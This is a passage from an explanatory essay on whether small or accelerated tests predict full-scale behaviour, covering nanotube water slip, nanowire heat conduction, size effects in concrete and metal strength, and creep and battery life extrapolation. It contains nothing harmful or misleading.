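Bocquet and Charlaix call their reasoning tentative, but experiments support it. When researchers squeezed water between two surfaces, it kept its ordinary viscosity down to a gap of one or two nanometres. Simulations, including those in *Revisiting the Green-Kubo relation for friction in nanofluidics* (2024), also put the limit at about one nanometre, provided the calculation allows for slip at the walls. Researchers can now go below that limit, and *Fluids at the Nanoscale* (2020) describes water moving through slits 0.34 nanometres high, the thickness of a single sheet of carbon atoms.

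Slip matters in much larger channels. The slip length, b, is how far behind the wall the liquid's speed would fall to zero if it kept falling at the same rate. In a round tube of radius R, slip multiplies the flow by

1 + 4b/R.

*Liquid-solid friction on crystalline surfaces* (Lizée and Siria, 2023) reviews measurements showing that water doesn't slip on clean, smooth glass, but that a water-repellent coating gives it a slip length of 16 nanometres. This slip increases the flow by less than 0.01% in a coated pipe one millimetre in radius, but makes it more than seven times as large in a coated tube ten nanometres in radius. If the slip length is the same at every size, measuring it once on a flat plate is enough to predict the flow in any tube with the same coating.

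### Water in carbon nanotubes

In carbon nanotubes, the slip length b does not stay the same. In one of the first measurements, Majumder, Chopra and colleagues (2005) reported in *Nanoscale hydrodynamics* that liquid passed through a membrane of nanotubes seven nanometres wide 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary theory predicts. To explain that flow, b would have to be at least nine micrometres, about a thousand times the eight nanometres that others measured on flat graphite. In tubes less than two nanometres wide, Holt and colleagues found water flowing more than 1,000 times faster than predicted.

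Both groups measured membranes containing huge numbers of tubes. Lizée and Siria explain that this made the results doubtful because it is hard to know how much of a membrane is open to the flow, and water may leak around the tubes. Simulations of clean tubes also gave much smaller flows than the experiments did.

Secchi, Marbach and colleagues (2016), in *Massive radius-dependent flow slippage in carbon nanotubes*, tested one tube at a time by fixing a single nanotube into the tip of a glass capillary and pushing water through it. The flow was too small to measure directly, so they watched how the jet leaving the tube moved plastic beads in the water outside. Across five carbon tubes with radii from 15 to 50 nanometres, the slip length was greater in narrower tubes, reaching 300 nanometres in the narrowest.

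By the slip formula, a slip length of 300 nanometres would multiply the flow in a very long tube of that radius by 81. The actual tube was only 700 nanometres long, and water also meets resistance as it enters and leaves. Accounting for that resistance with the standard formula reduces the gain to about 27 times. An engineer using the slip length of flat graphite would have expected a gain of only about three times.

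The wall's material also matters. Secchi and colleagues found no significant slip in boron nitride tubes, whose atoms are arranged like those in carbon nanotubes. In simulations by Thiemann, Schran and colleagues (2022), reported in *Water flow in single-wall nanotubes*, carbon had about a fifth of the friction of boron nitride, but water slipped considerably on boron nitride too.

The very high early values may still be possible. Lizée and Siria report a later estimate of 20 micrometres for the slip length in a single carbon tube five nanometres wide. That would multiply the flow in a long tube by about 32,000, within the range Majumder and colleagues reported. But the researchers calculated this estimate from the electric current carried by dissolved salt, using several assumptions, and did not measure the flow of water under pressure.

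Theorists are still looking for the cause. Ambrosetti, Silvestrelli and colleagues (2026) suggest that quantum mechanics may be involved. In *Ballistic atomic transport in narrow carbon nanotubes*, they calculated how single helium atoms move through a tube 0.68 nanometres wide. Even at 200 metres a second, a helium atom behaves as a wave longer than the wall's repeating pattern, so it does not bump over each wall atom in turn. At absolute zero, in a perfect tube, a helium atom below a certain speed cannot lose energy to the wall. With realistic defects, it could still travel more than a micrometre between collisions.

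Ambrosetti and colleagues hope to extend the idea to other molecules at room temperature. Their calculation is weak evidence about water, because water molecules are more than four times heavier than helium atoms and attract one another strongly. Without an accepted theory of how b depends on the radius, an experimenter cannot use a wide nanotube as a model of a narrow one.

### Water between two crystals

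Confinement also changes how water responds to an electric field. The dielectric constant measures how much a material weakens a field inside it. Ordinary water has a value of about 80, so opposite charges attract each other about 80 times less strongly in water than in empty space. This is a large part of why salt dissolves.

Fumagalli, Esfandiar and colleagues (2018), in *Anomalously low dielectric constant of confined water*, built more than 40 devices in which water filled a flat gap, 1 to 300 nanometres high, between graphite and boron nitride. They held a fine, electrically charged tip above each device and measured how strongly the field pulled on it. They used this pull and the known shape of the device to calculate the water's dielectric constant at right angles to the walls.

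| Height of the gap | Dielectric constant |
|---|---|
| About 100 nanometres or more | About 80 |
| 10 nanometres | 15.5 |
| 3.8 nanometres | 4.4 |
| 1.4 nanometres | 2.3 |

Water molecules normally turn to line up with a field. Next to a wall they apparently cannot turn towards it, so they contribute almost nothing. Fumagalli and colleagues explained the results with a layer about 0.74 nanometres thick on each wall, with a dielectric constant of 2.1, and ordinary water in between. In a gap of height h, measured in nanometres, the average value is then

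h / [1.48/2.1 + (h − 1.48)/80].

This gives 12 for the ten-nanometre gap and 5.2 for the 3.8-nanometre gap, both fairly close to the measurements. In gaps wider than about two nanometres, the ratio of the layer's thickness to the gap's height is therefore enough to predict the response. In narrower gaps the two layers meet and no ordinary water remains, so a reaction between dissolved salts shrunk into such a gap would run in a different solvent. The experiment did not measure the response parallel to the walls, so it doesn't fully describe the water's electrical behaviour.

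### Heat in thin silicon wires

In water, the ordinary law of heat conduction should hold down to about a nanometre, by an argument like the one for viscosity. In silicon, the law fails at much larger sizes. Crystal vibrations called phonons carry the heat, and according to *Energy Dissipation and Transport in Nanoscale Devices* (2010), they travel between 0.1 and 1 micrometre before they scatter. In a wire thinner than that distance, they hit the surface first, so the wire conducts heat less well than a large block of silicon.

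This seems to be the same effect that the Knudsen number describes in gases, with phonons in place of gas molecules, but it is not the whole explanation. If it were, the conductivity of a very thin wire would be proportional to its diameter. The 2010 review describes very rough wires, less than 50 nanometres wide, with a hundredth of the thermal conductivity of a large crystal. The phonons' mean free path alone cannot account for so large a drop.

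Heat flow in thin wires also depends on the ratio of diameter to surface roughness, as flow in pipes does. The model in *Impact of Phonon Surface Roughness Scattering on Thermal Conductivity* (2009) fits measurements on wires thinner than 115 nanometres. In the model, the thermal conductivity of the thinnest of these wires is proportional to (D/Δ)², where D is the diameter and Δ is the typical height of the surface bumps. Halving the diameter therefore cuts the conductivity to a quarter if the bumps stay the same height.

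Small size affects electrical conduction much less than heat conduction. *Nanowires for heat conversion* (2021) reports silicon wires that lost up to 99% of their heat conductivity while keeping their electrical performance. Electrons travel much shorter distances between collisions than phonons do, so they reach the surface less often. A wire this small can therefore stand in well for a larger one in electrical tests, even though it does so poorly in thermal tests.

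Lower conductivity also reduces the time saved by shrinking. By the n² rule for diffusion, a silicon wire 40 nanometres thick should lose heat through its ends a million times faster than a wire of the same shape 40 micrometres thick. If the thin wire's surface is so rough that it conducts 100 times worse, it cools only about 10,000 times faster. For the thinnest wires, about a nanometre across, shrinking may not even lower conductivity. *Thermal transport in ultrathin Si nanowires* (2022) reports no consensus on how well they conduct heat or on how their conductivity changes with size.

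## Does a tiny specimen have the strength of a large part?

Strength can change with size, as a silicon wire's heat conductivity does. A small copy of a bar can usually withstand more stress (force per unit area) than the original before it breaks or bends permanently, which engineers call a size effect. An engineer who designs the large part from the copy's strength will therefore make it too weak. Textbook theory gives each material a limiting stress, and if that limit were fixed, a bar and a copy 100 times smaller would fail at the same stress.

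### The weakest link

Glass and ceramics break at flaws, such as scratches and pores. The stress needed to break a piece is inversely proportional to the square root of the length of its worst flaw, so a flaw four times longer halves the strength. *On Strength of Brittle Nanomaterials* (2018) therefore treats the strength of a brittle material as a matter of chance rather than a property of the material. A larger piece is more likely to contain a bad flaw, so it tends to be weaker.

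The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull turned this into a rule in 1939. Imagine the piece as a chain of n equal links that breaks when any one link breaks. If a single link survives a stress σ with probability exp[−(σ/σ₀)^m], the whole chain survives with probability

exp[−n(σ/σ₀)^m].

Two pieces have the same chance of surviving when nσ^m is the same for both. Since n is proportional to the volume V,

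strength ∝ V^(−1/m).

*Finite-Size Effects on Return Interval Distributions for Weakest-Link-Scaling Systems* (2013) gives the same rule in terms of the number of links. The exponent m, the Weibull modulus, is higher when the strengths of identical specimens vary less.

A 1/100-scale model has a millionth of the prototype's volume. If m is 10, a plausible value for a ceramic, the model is about four times as strong as the prototype (1,000,000^(1/10)). If m is 5, it is about 16 times as strong, and if m is 50, only about 1.3 times.

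An engineer can estimate m by breaking many small specimens and measuring the scatter in their strengths. For an m of 10, the standard deviation is about 12% of the average strength. But an engineer who takes m to be 12 when it is really 10 will calculate a strength ratio of 3.2 instead of 4, and so overestimate the prototype's strength by about a quarter. The specimens must also have the same kinds of flaws as the prototype, which is unlikely if they come from the best part of a casting and the prototype includes the worst.

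The rule also assumes that the first crack to grow breaks the whole piece. *Size effects in statistical fracture* (2009) notes that many materials take considerable damage before they break, and that cracks can affect one another over long distances. Some researchers expected these complications to stop mattering in large enough pieces, but nobody had rigorously proved it. *Fracture strength* (2014) found that in many such materials Weibull's formula does not keep its form when small regions combine into larger ones. In those materials, the m measured on small specimens would be wrong for a large part.

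### Cracks in concrete

Concrete is one of these materials. A reinforced beam can develop a long crack and still carry more load, so the weakest-link argument does not apply to it. In 1984 Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, proposed a law based on energy instead:

σ = B fₜ / √(1 + D/D₀).

Here σ is the stress at which the beam fails, calculated from its load and dimensions, D is its depth and fₜ is the concrete's tensile strength. B depends on the beam's shape, and D₀ is the depth around which the size effect becomes important.

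A crack needs energy to grow, and it gets that energy from the surrounding concrete, which springs back as the crack opens. If one beam is ten times deeper and longer than another of the same width, a crack through the same fraction of its depth is ten times longer and uses ten times as much energy. But the region that springs back is ten times larger in both directions, so at the same stress it releases a hundred times as much energy. The larger beam therefore fails at a lower stress.

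Very small beams behave differently from large ones because concrete cracks across a zone of fine cracks rather than along a clean line. Dönmez and Bažant (2018), in *Critique of Critical Shear Crack Theory (CSCT) for fib Model Code Articles*, give the length of this zone as about half a metre in concrete, compared with micrometres in metals. In a small beam, the zone fills much of the cross-section, so most of the material carries its full share of the load and strength hardly depends on size. In a very large beam, strength falls as 1/√D, where D is the beam's size.

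Older tests of the law mixed results from different concretes. In *Cohesive crack, size effect, crack band and work-of-fracture models*, Hoover and Bažant (2014) analysed 140 beams cast from a single batch. The beams were 40 to 500 millimetres deep, with notches up to 30% of their depth. For notches deeper than 15% of the beam's depth, fitting the law gave the same value for the energy needed to start a crack as a detailed calculation covering all the tests. Beams without notches follow a different formula, in which strength levels off at large depths, so an engineer must know how a structure will crack before choosing a formula to scale up its strength.

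With the right formula, a few small beams are enough to predict a large one. Squaring Bažant's law and turning it upside down gives

1/σ² = (1 + D/D₀)/(B fₜ)²,

which is a straight line when plotted against D. Suppose notched beams 100 and 400 millimetres deep fail at 4.08 and 2.89 megapascals (MPa), a megapascal being about ten atmospheres. Then 1/σ² is 0.06 and 0.12. The line through these points reaches 0.84 at a depth of four metres, which gives a strength of 1.09 MPa, about a quarter of the smallest beam's. The prediction depends on a long extrapolation, so small errors in the two tests would matter a good deal.

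Builders took a long time to act on this. According to Dönmez and Bažant, experiments in Stuttgart, Toronto and Tokyo had shown half a century earlier that large reinforced beams are weaker in shear failure, where a diagonal crack cuts through the beam. The American Concrete Institute argued for three decades before approving Bažant's law for its 2019 code, with D₀ set at ten inches. By that formula, a beam four metres deep fails at about a third of the shear stress that breaks its 1/20-scale model.

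Engineers still disagree about the cause. According to a rival theory, which the Swiss code has adopted, large beams are weaker because their cracks open wider and transmit less force. Dönmez and Bažant simulated beams 110 and 924 millimetres deep and found that the crack carried 18% of the shear force in the small beam and 2.9% in the large one. They conclude that crack width cannot control the failure. Bažant is defending his own law, but the two theories predict nearly the same loss of strength, so the practical warning about large beams applies whichever is right.

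### Twisted copper wires

Most metals bend permanently before they break. Hutchinson (2000), in *Plasticity at the micron scale*, notes that classical plasticity theory, which describes this behaviour, contains no length scale, so it cannot predict a size effect.

In 1994 Fleck and colleagues tested copper wires from 12 to 170 micrometres in diameter, pulling some and twisting others. Wires of every size had essentially the same strength when pulled, but when twisted, the thinnest were about three times as strong as the thickest, after correction for their diameters.

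A metal deforms permanently when planes of atoms in its crystals slide over one another. Each plane slips gradually, as a line defect called a dislocation moves across it like a ruck across a carpet. Dislocations multiply as the metal deforms and block each other's movement, which is why repeated bending makes a copper wire harder to bend.

Pulling stretches every part of a wire equally, but twisting deforms the surface most and the centre not at all. The crystal needs extra dislocations to fit the more deformed layers to the less deformed ones, and their number is proportional to how steeply the deformation changes with distance. For the same twist at the surface, that change is 14 times steeper in the 12-micrometre wire than in the 170-micrometre wire. The stress needed for further slip is roughly

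τ = cμb√(ρₛ + ρ_g),

where ρₛ is the density of ordinary dislocations, ρ_g the density of the extra ones, μ the metal's shear stiffness, b the distance between atoms along the slip and c a constant.

The length missing from the classical theory is about four micrometres for the copper wires. Deformation also changes steeply under the point of a hardness tester, where the size effect extends to larger sizes. Hutchinson shows measurements on tungsten in which hardness depended on dent size for dents up to about 100 micrometres across.

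### Nickel and gold pillars

Ten years after Fleck's tests, Uchic, Dimiduk and colleagues reported a size effect even without this uneven deformation (*Sample Dimensions Influence Strength and Crystal Plasticity*). They used an ion beam to carve pillars out of single crystals and compressed them with a flat diamond, which should deform a straight pillar evenly. *Averaging Molecular Dynamics simulations to study the slow-strain rate behavior* (2026) gives the diameters as 0.5 to 20 micrometres. The narrower pillars were stronger.

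In a follow-up on pure nickel, Dimiduk, Uchic and Parthasarathy (2005) tested pillars 1 to 40 micrometres wide and found strengths up to 15 times that of ordinary nickel. Frick, Clark and colleagues, in *Size effect on strength and strain hardening of [111] nickel*, tested pillars down to less than 200 nanometres wide. Strength in their tests was proportional to diameter to the power −0.69, so a pillar ten times thinner was about five times stronger.

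Gold showed an even larger effect. In *Nanoscale gold pillars strengthened through dislocation starvation*, Greer and Nix (2006) compressed pillars ranging from 7.45 micrometres down to 290 nanometres in diameter. The narrowest withstood 800 MPa, about 50 times the strength of bulk gold. Its stiffness was close to the normal 43 GPa, so stiffness carried over between sizes but strength did not. An earlier paper by Greer, Oliver and Nix, *Size Dependence of Mechanical Properties of Gold at the Micron Scale*, had reported a strength of nearly 2,000 MPa for a 710-nanometre pillar. It also gave the stiffness as 186 GPa, more than four times the normal value, so the later strength figure is more believable.

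Greer and Nix proposed that small crystals run out of dislocations. A dislocation may have to travel about a micrometre before it produces another. In a narrower pillar it reaches the surface first and disappears. A pillar with no mobile dislocations left cannot deform further until new ones form, which takes a very high stress. In one compressed pillar, Greer and Nix found only two dislocations, neither of which the load could move. Berkeley Lab reported more direct evidence from an electron microscope, which showed defects leaving a 150-nanometre nickel pillar during compression until none remained.

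Starvation may explain the strength of pillars a few hundred nanometres wide, but something else must strengthen those several micrometres wide. In *Dislocation structures and their relationship to strength in deformed nickel microcrystals*, Norfleet, Dimiduk and colleagues (2008) cut open nickel pillars from one to 20 micrometres wide and found that on average they had gained dislocations during compression. The known causes of strengthening did not fully account for the strength of the smaller ones.

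An experiment by Bei and colleagues separated the effect of size from the effect of the number of dislocations. They grew molybdenum-alloy pillars inside another metal and dissolved that metal away, so no ion beam touched the pillars. *Plasticity of Micrometer-Scale Single-Crystals in Compression* (Uchic, Shade and Dimiduk, 2008), a review of the field, reports the results. Pillars that probably had no defects yielded at about 9,300 MPa whatever their size. Pillars already full of dislocations were much weaker, and their strength did not depend on size either. Only pillars between these extremes showed a size effect. A rule such as Frick's therefore applies to a crystal with a particular history, and an engineer cannot use one exponent for every piece of nickel.

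The tests also exaggerate the effect somewhat, partly because many pillars are narrower at the top than at the base. In their review, Uchic and colleagues calculate that in a pillar three times as tall as it is wide, a taper of 4.5 degrees makes the stress at the base 55% lower than at the top. *Smaller is stronger* (2009) argues that the trend is also much weaker if strength is defined as the stress at which a pillar starts to deform evenly, instead of the stress at a fixed amount of compression. Narrower pillars still harden faster as they deform, so size still affects the result.

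### Grains

The pillars of nickel and gold were mostly single crystals, while ordinary metal parts consist of many small crystals, or grains. Dislocations have difficulty crossing from one grain to the next, so finer grains usually make a metal stronger. The Hall–Petch rule gives the yield strength as

σ = σ₀ + k/√d,

where d is the grain diameter and σ₀ and k depend on the metal. With typical values for copper, 25 MPa and 0.12 MPa·√m, reducing the grains from 100 micrometres to one raises the strength from 37 to 145 MPa. The part itself does not have to change size. A small casting cools faster than a large one and usually has finer grains, so two castings poured from the same ladle can have different strengths.

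The rule stops working for the finest grains. It predicts that metals keep getting stronger as their grains shrink, reaching about 1,700 MPa for copper with grains five nanometres across, but many metals begin to soften once their grains are smaller than roughly 10 to 20 nanometres. At that size, so much of the metal lies at the grain boundaries that the grains can slide past one another.

Fine grains can also reduce the effect of specimen size. *Micro-mechanical response of ultrafine grain and nanocrystalline tantalum* found no significant difference in yield strength between pillars one and two micrometres wide. The grains were only 100 to 200 nanometres across, so dislocations met a grain boundary long before they could reach the surface. But the pillar widths differed only by a factor of two, which is a narrow range. *Grain size and sample size interact to determine strength* (2008) found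 that the effects of grain size and specimen size influence each other in nickel foils, which existing theories did not allow for.

A specimen can be much wider than the spacing between the obstacles that block dislocations and still not have the strength of a large part. In aluminium alloyed with copper, these obstacles are tiny copper-rich particles. *An analysis of the influence of the precipitate type* (2020) reported a size effect in some pillars two micrometres wide, even though the spacing between particles was less than a hundredth of the pillar's width. It expected little size effect in pillars at least five micrometres wide. Wharry (2019) reviewed tests on nine materials to look for a general relation between a material's internal structure and the specimen size needed.

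| Material and test | Specimen size and strength |
|---|---|
| Tungsten crystal, hardness test | Size effect disappears in dents wider than about 100 micrometres |
| Nickel crystal, compression | Roughly like bulk from 20 micrometres, though often still slightly stronger at larger sizes |
| Iron–silicon crystal, compression | Still more than 100 MPa too strong at 4 micrometres |
| Aluminium–copper crystal, compression | Little size effect expected from 5 micrometres |
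| Deeply notched concrete beam, bending | Strength keeps falling as depth increases |

The iron–silicon result comes from *Deformation of micrometer and mm-sized Fe2.4wt.%Si single- and bi-crystals* (2020), which compared pillars as narrow as one micrometre with others 2.5 millimetres wide.

### What small specimens are good for

Tiny pillars can reveal processes that are hidden in a large specimen. When researchers compress a 20-micrometre nickel pillar by 20%, it shortens in hundreds or thousands of separate jumps, and they can measure the size and duration of each one. In a large piece, so many jumps overlap that the metal seems to flow smoothly. Small jumps are much more common than large ones, and according to the review by Uchic and colleagues, their sizes follow a power law similar to that of earthquakes.

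Pillars are less reliable for ranking alloys. *Plate-like precipitate effects on plasticity of Al-Cu alloys* (2019) compared an aluminium–copper alloy with pure aluminium. In large pillars the copper added a nearly constant amount of strength, but in 500-nanometre pillars the alloy was no stronger than pure aluminium. An automated search for strong alloys that used pillars of that size would miss the benefit of adding copper.

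Small tests can also supply data for calculations that work up from atoms to whole parts, but these calculations are still incomplete. *Averaging Molecular Dynamics simulations to study the slow-strain rate behavior* reproduced the trend in the pillar experiments, but its yield stresses were much higher than the measured ones because dislocations formed differently in the simulated crystals. For concrete, *A blended approach for evolving phase fields using peridynamics* (2026) matched the measured size effect in beams more closely. It needed only a few properties of the concrete, but the beams were laboratory specimens.

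Shrinking a strength test hardly makes it faster. A metal's strength depends on how fast it is deformed, so a fair comparison has to use the same rate at both sizes. At a typical rate of 0.01% per second, compressing a pillar by 10% takes 17 minutes whether it is a micrometre or a metre tall. Carving the micrometre pillar with an ion beam takes from a couple of hours to several days. Creep and fatigue tests can take years at any size.

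For everyday engineering, the better choice is usually a specimen that is small but still much larger than the metal's grains. The small punch test uses a disc of this kind, typically eight millimetres across and half a millimetre thick. A technician clamps its edge and pushes a ball 2.5 millimetres wide through the middle while a machine records the force and the bending. The test is useful for power stations, where engineers can cut a disc from a working pipe without ruining it, and for reactor steel, which is scarce and radioactive.

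The disc bends and stretches in a complicated way, so the engineer needs a calibration to convert the force into a strength. The usual formula for yield strength is

σ = αF/h²,

where F is the force at which the disc starts to bend permanently and h is its thickness. Researchers find the constant α by testing the same alloys with both discs and full-sized bars. Published values for steel range from roughly 0.35 to 0.5, partly because researchers choose F in different ways. If a half-millimetre disc starts to yield at 250 newtons, its estimated strength is therefore anywhere from 350 to 500 MPa. With a calibration for the same type of steel, the error is much smaller, often around 10% for tensile strength and somewhat more for yield strength.

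Automation can reduce only part of this error. Punching a thousand discs with a robot would average out most of the random scatter, but a wrong α would shift every result in the same direction. The discs would also contain only about 25 cubic centimetres of metal, or 0.02% of a one-tonne steel casting, so they could easily miss the large pore where the casting will break.

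## Can years of wear be reproduced in weeks?

A small piece of hot steel creeps no faster than a large one, so using a smaller part does not shorten a creep test. To learn in weeks how a part will age over decades, an engineer has to speed up the ageing itself, by keeping the part the same size and adding heat, load, voltage or radiation. Manufacturers have run these accelerated tests for many decades, according to *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007), which notes that they use physical theory or past experience to justify, "correctly or incorrectly", extrapolating the results to normal use.

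### Heat and the Arrhenius formula

Many kinds of ageing are chemical reactions or movements of atoms through a solid. In both, an atom has to get over an energy barrier, and heat helps more atoms do so. The height of the barrier is the activation energy, Eₐ, which engineers usually give in electronvolts (eV). By the Arrhenius formula, the ageing speed-up is

exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 eV per kelvin.

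An electronic part that normally works at 25 °C might be tested at 85 °C. The reciprocals of these temperatures in kelvin, 1/298.15 and 1/358.15, differ by 0.000562, so an activation energy of 0.7 eV gives a speed-up of e^4.56, or about 96. With 0.5 eV, the speed-up is only about 26. If the part fails after 1,000 hours in the test, it should last about 11 years in use if the activation energy is 0.7 eV, but only about three years if it is 0.5 eV.

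The tester can estimate the activation energy by running a second test at another temperature. At 105 °C, the same part should fail after about 300 hours if the activation energy is 0.7 eV and after about 420 hours if it is 0.5 eV. The lifetimes of identical parts often differ by more than this 120-hour gap, so the tester must test many parts to tell the two values apart.

For other kinds of stress, engineers often use a power law. *Accelerated Life Testing* gives the speed-up as the ratio of test stress to normal stress, raised to a power n that depends on how the part fails. If n is 3, doubling the voltage or load makes the part fail in one-eighth of the time.

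All these formulas hold only if the same mechanism causes failure in the test and in use, an assumption the standards body ASTM calls "crucial" to the final estimate. Suppose a part can fail through corrosion or through a failed seal. At 85 °C, corrosion, with an activation energy of 1 eV, destroys the part after 1,000 hours. The seal, with an activation energy of only 0.3 eV, would last 5,000 hours, so every part in the test corrodes before its seal fails. At 25 °C, corrosion takes 77 years but the seal fails after four. The test would therefore overestimate the part's life almost twentyfold, even though its estimate for corrosion was correct.

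### Creep and the Larson–Miller formula

Hot metal breaks if it creeps for long enough. This matters most in the steam pipes of power stations, which may run at 600 °C for decades. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code limits the stress on a steel based partly on the stress that would break it after 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years.

Few manufacturers want to wait that long to sell a new steel. In 1952 F. R. Larson and J. Miller proposed a way to replace time with temperature. At a given stress, they assumed, the quantity

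T(C + log t)

is the same for every test, where T is the temperature in kelvins, t the hours until the specimen breaks and C a constant, often about 20 for steel. The logarithm is to base 10.

For 100,000 hours at 600 °C, the quantity is 873.15 × (20 + 5), or 21,829. Reaching the same value at 650 °C requires log t to be 21,829/923.15 − 20, or 3.646, which makes t about 4,400 hours. A six-month test at 650 °C can therefore stand in for 11 years at 600 °C, a speed-up of about 23 times.

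*A Critical Analysis of the Conventionally Employed Creep Lifing Methods* checked the method on a steel with a long test record. It fitted the formula to tests shorter than 5,000 hours and compared the predictions with the results of longer tests. The fit was reasonable at lower temperatures, but at higher temperatures the predicted curves differed in shape from the measured ones.

### The steel that was weaker than its rating

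Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed Grade 91, a steel with about 9% chromium, in the 1970s. Power companies adopted it because it allowed hotter, more efficient plants. In 1995 a European committee estimated that it would withstand 94 MPa at 600 °C for 100,000 hours. The committee based the estimate on about 1,500 broken specimens, but only 11 of them had lasted more than 50,000 hours.

Ten years later the committee had longer tests, which Cipolla and Gabrel analysed in *New Creep Rupture Assessment of Grade 91*. Two of the formulas they tried gave creep rupture strengths of 84 and 86 MPa. The Larson–Miller formula still gave 94 MPa, which they called a "dangerous" overestimate. Meanwhile, the estimated strength of Grade 92, a stronger related steel, had fallen from 123 to 113 MPa.

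The estimate fell again when researchers fitted low-stress and high-stress tests separately instead of fitting one curve to all the data. Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe*, using 452 broken specimens from 11 batches of Grade 91. They put the boundary at about the stress where the steel begins to deform permanently, which they took to be half the stress that leaves it permanently stretched by 0.2%.

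| Data and method | Strength of Grade 91 for 100,000 hours at 600 °C |
|---|---|
| European committee, 1995 | 94 MPa |
| Cipolla and Gabrel, Larson–Miller | 94 MPa |
| Cipolla and Gabrel, two other formulas | 84 and 86 MPa |
| Kimura and colleagues, all tests together | 83 to 87 MPa |
| Kimura and colleagues, low stress fitted separately | 78 MPa |

The drop from 94 to 78 MPa matters because creep life is very sensitive to stress. According to the low-stress formula of Kimura and colleagues, average steel loaded to 94 MPa at 600 °C breaks after about 41,000 hours instead of 100,000.

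Much of the error comes from the constant C. Kimura's team found that C for tubes was about 36 at high stress and 21 at low stress. Suppose a specimen breaks after 4,400 hours at 650 °C. An identical one under the same load at 600 °C should last about 820,000 hours if C is 36, but only about 113,000 if C is 21. An engineer who finds C from short, heavily loaded tests and applies it to a lightly loaded pipe may therefore overestimate the pipe's life sevenfold.

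Designers do leave a margin. The ASME code allows no more than 67% of the average breaking stress at this temperature, according to Kimura (2024) in *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards*. For a rating of 94 MPa, the limit is 63 MPa. By the newer formula, average steel would still last about 270,000 hours at that stress. But some batches are much weaker than average, and welded joints are usually weaker than the plain pipe.

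*Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel* (Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura, 2025) reports steam leaks at plant welds after about 33,000 hours in Grade 122 steel, which has about 11% chromium, and after about 65,000 hours in Grade 91. It attributes the leaks mainly to the actual strength being lower than assumed. Japanese organisations have reviewed these steels about every five years since 2005 and have lowered the ratings each time. ASME also cut its allowable stresses for Grade 91 in 2021, though Combined Cycle Journal's *HRSG DESIGN* attributes that cut mainly to uneven manufacturing quality.

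### What changed inside the metal

Grade 91 gets its strength from a fine internal structure called tempered martensite, which is full of dislocations that block one another. Two kinds of particle hold this structure in place: chromium-rich carbides, mostly along the boundaries, and much finer particles of vanadium or niobium combined with carbon or nitrogen.

*Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (Sawada, 2026) describes how this structure breaks down. The dislocations gradually disappear and the martensite turns into larger, softer regions. Under high stress this happens evenly throughout the steel, but under low stress it happens first along the old grain boundaries, and deformation can then concentrate in the soft strips that form there. The particles also coarsen, with large ones growing as small ones dissolve, and large, widely spaced particles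 block dislocations less well.

A compound of chromium, vanadium, niobium and nitrogen, called the Z phase, also forms slowly and consumes the fine particles that had strengthened the steel. More chromium makes it form sooner, so the problem is worse for steels near the 12% end of the range.

A heavily loaded specimen breaks before most of this aging has happened, so the test measures the strength of fresh steel rather than the aged steel that a pipe in service depends on. Kimura's team found that specimens that failed within 10,000 hours had often narrowed by more than 80% at the break, while some that lasted much longer at 650 °C had narrowed by less than 20%. A pipe that has aged this way might therefore give less warning before it fails.

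### Tests that last for decades

Researchers discovered much of this only because Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) kept its tests running. It began its creep programme in 1966 and now has 500 machines in Tsukuba, each pulling on a specimen in a furnace. According to NIMS (2024), its longest test has run for more than 40 years, a world record. The machines' frames date from the 1960s, but engineers have replaced the furnaces and temperature controls. NIMS also keeps about 12,000 broken specimens so researchers can look for changes that nobody knew to look for when the specimens were tested.

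Some of its results contradict what shorter tests had suggested. Sawada reports graphite, which can start a fracture, in a carbon steel held at 400 °C for 232,983 hours, or nearly 27 years. Japanese standards had listed graphite as a risk only above 425 °C.

Short tests can also rank steels wrongly. Manufacturers can give a steel with 2.25% chromium either a martensitic structure or a softer one. In short tests at 550 °C the martensitic version was far stronger, but in tests lasting many years the two were equally strong, because both starting structures had disappeared. Researchers who relied on short tests to find better steels would therefore select for an advantage that does not last.

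Not all steels behave this way. In the *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* (2020), short tests correctly predicted the long-term strength of a steel with 5% chromium but overestimated that of two other steels. An engineer cannot tell from the short-term curves alone whether they will overestimate a steel's long-term strength.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust temperature as a substitute for time. Some think temperature's effect on Grade 91's life changes as the steel ages, so no single C can be right. Yaguchi and colleagues tested this on pipes from working power stations, some of which had run for about 148,000 hours, using loads close to those in service and temperatures up to 700 °C. C stayed between 18 and 21 in the plain steel, which agrees well with the low-stress value Kimura's team found for tubes.

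This is good evidence that heat can safely speed up the last part of a pipe's life. It is weaker evidence about new steel, because most of the slow changes had probably already happened in the power station. Used parts still save time, because they have already been through years of ageing and the researcher has to wait only for the rest.

Kimura's 2024 report says engineers consider extrapolation for new steel reliable only up to about three times the length of the tests. Designers of some new reactors want them to last 60 years, or about 500,000 hours, which would require tests of up to 20 years.

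### Predicting a battery's death from its youth

Battery researchers can save time without putting extra stress on the battery by running a normal test, stopping it early and predicting how it would have ended. Doctors do something similar when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure.

Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, repeatedly fast-charged and discharged 124 commercial lithium-ion cells. The cells lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles before their capacity fell to 80% of its rated value, the study's definition of end of life. Capacity after 100 cycles did not show which cells would wear out early, since in the median cell it had risen by 0.2%.

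A cell's voltage falls as it discharges, and the way it falls gave early warning of failure. The researchers recorded how much charge a cell had delivered at each voltage, then subtracted the curve for the tenth cycle from the curve for the hundredth. The difference was small and even in cells that would last, but varied much more from one voltage to another in cells that would fail early. Even a simple formula based mainly on this variation predicted lifetime fairly well.

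The best version was off by 9.1% on average for cells outside its training data. Another version used only the first five cycles to sort cells into short-lived and long-lived, with an error of 4.9%. Attia and colleagues (2021) point out that 100 cycles is about 12% of the average life, so the method shortens a test roughly eightfold.

The formula saves time only after the slow tests are done, because the researchers had to run 41 cells until they failed to find out which early signs it should use. All the cells were of one commercial type, and a different chemistry might fail without leaving a trace in the early voltage curves.

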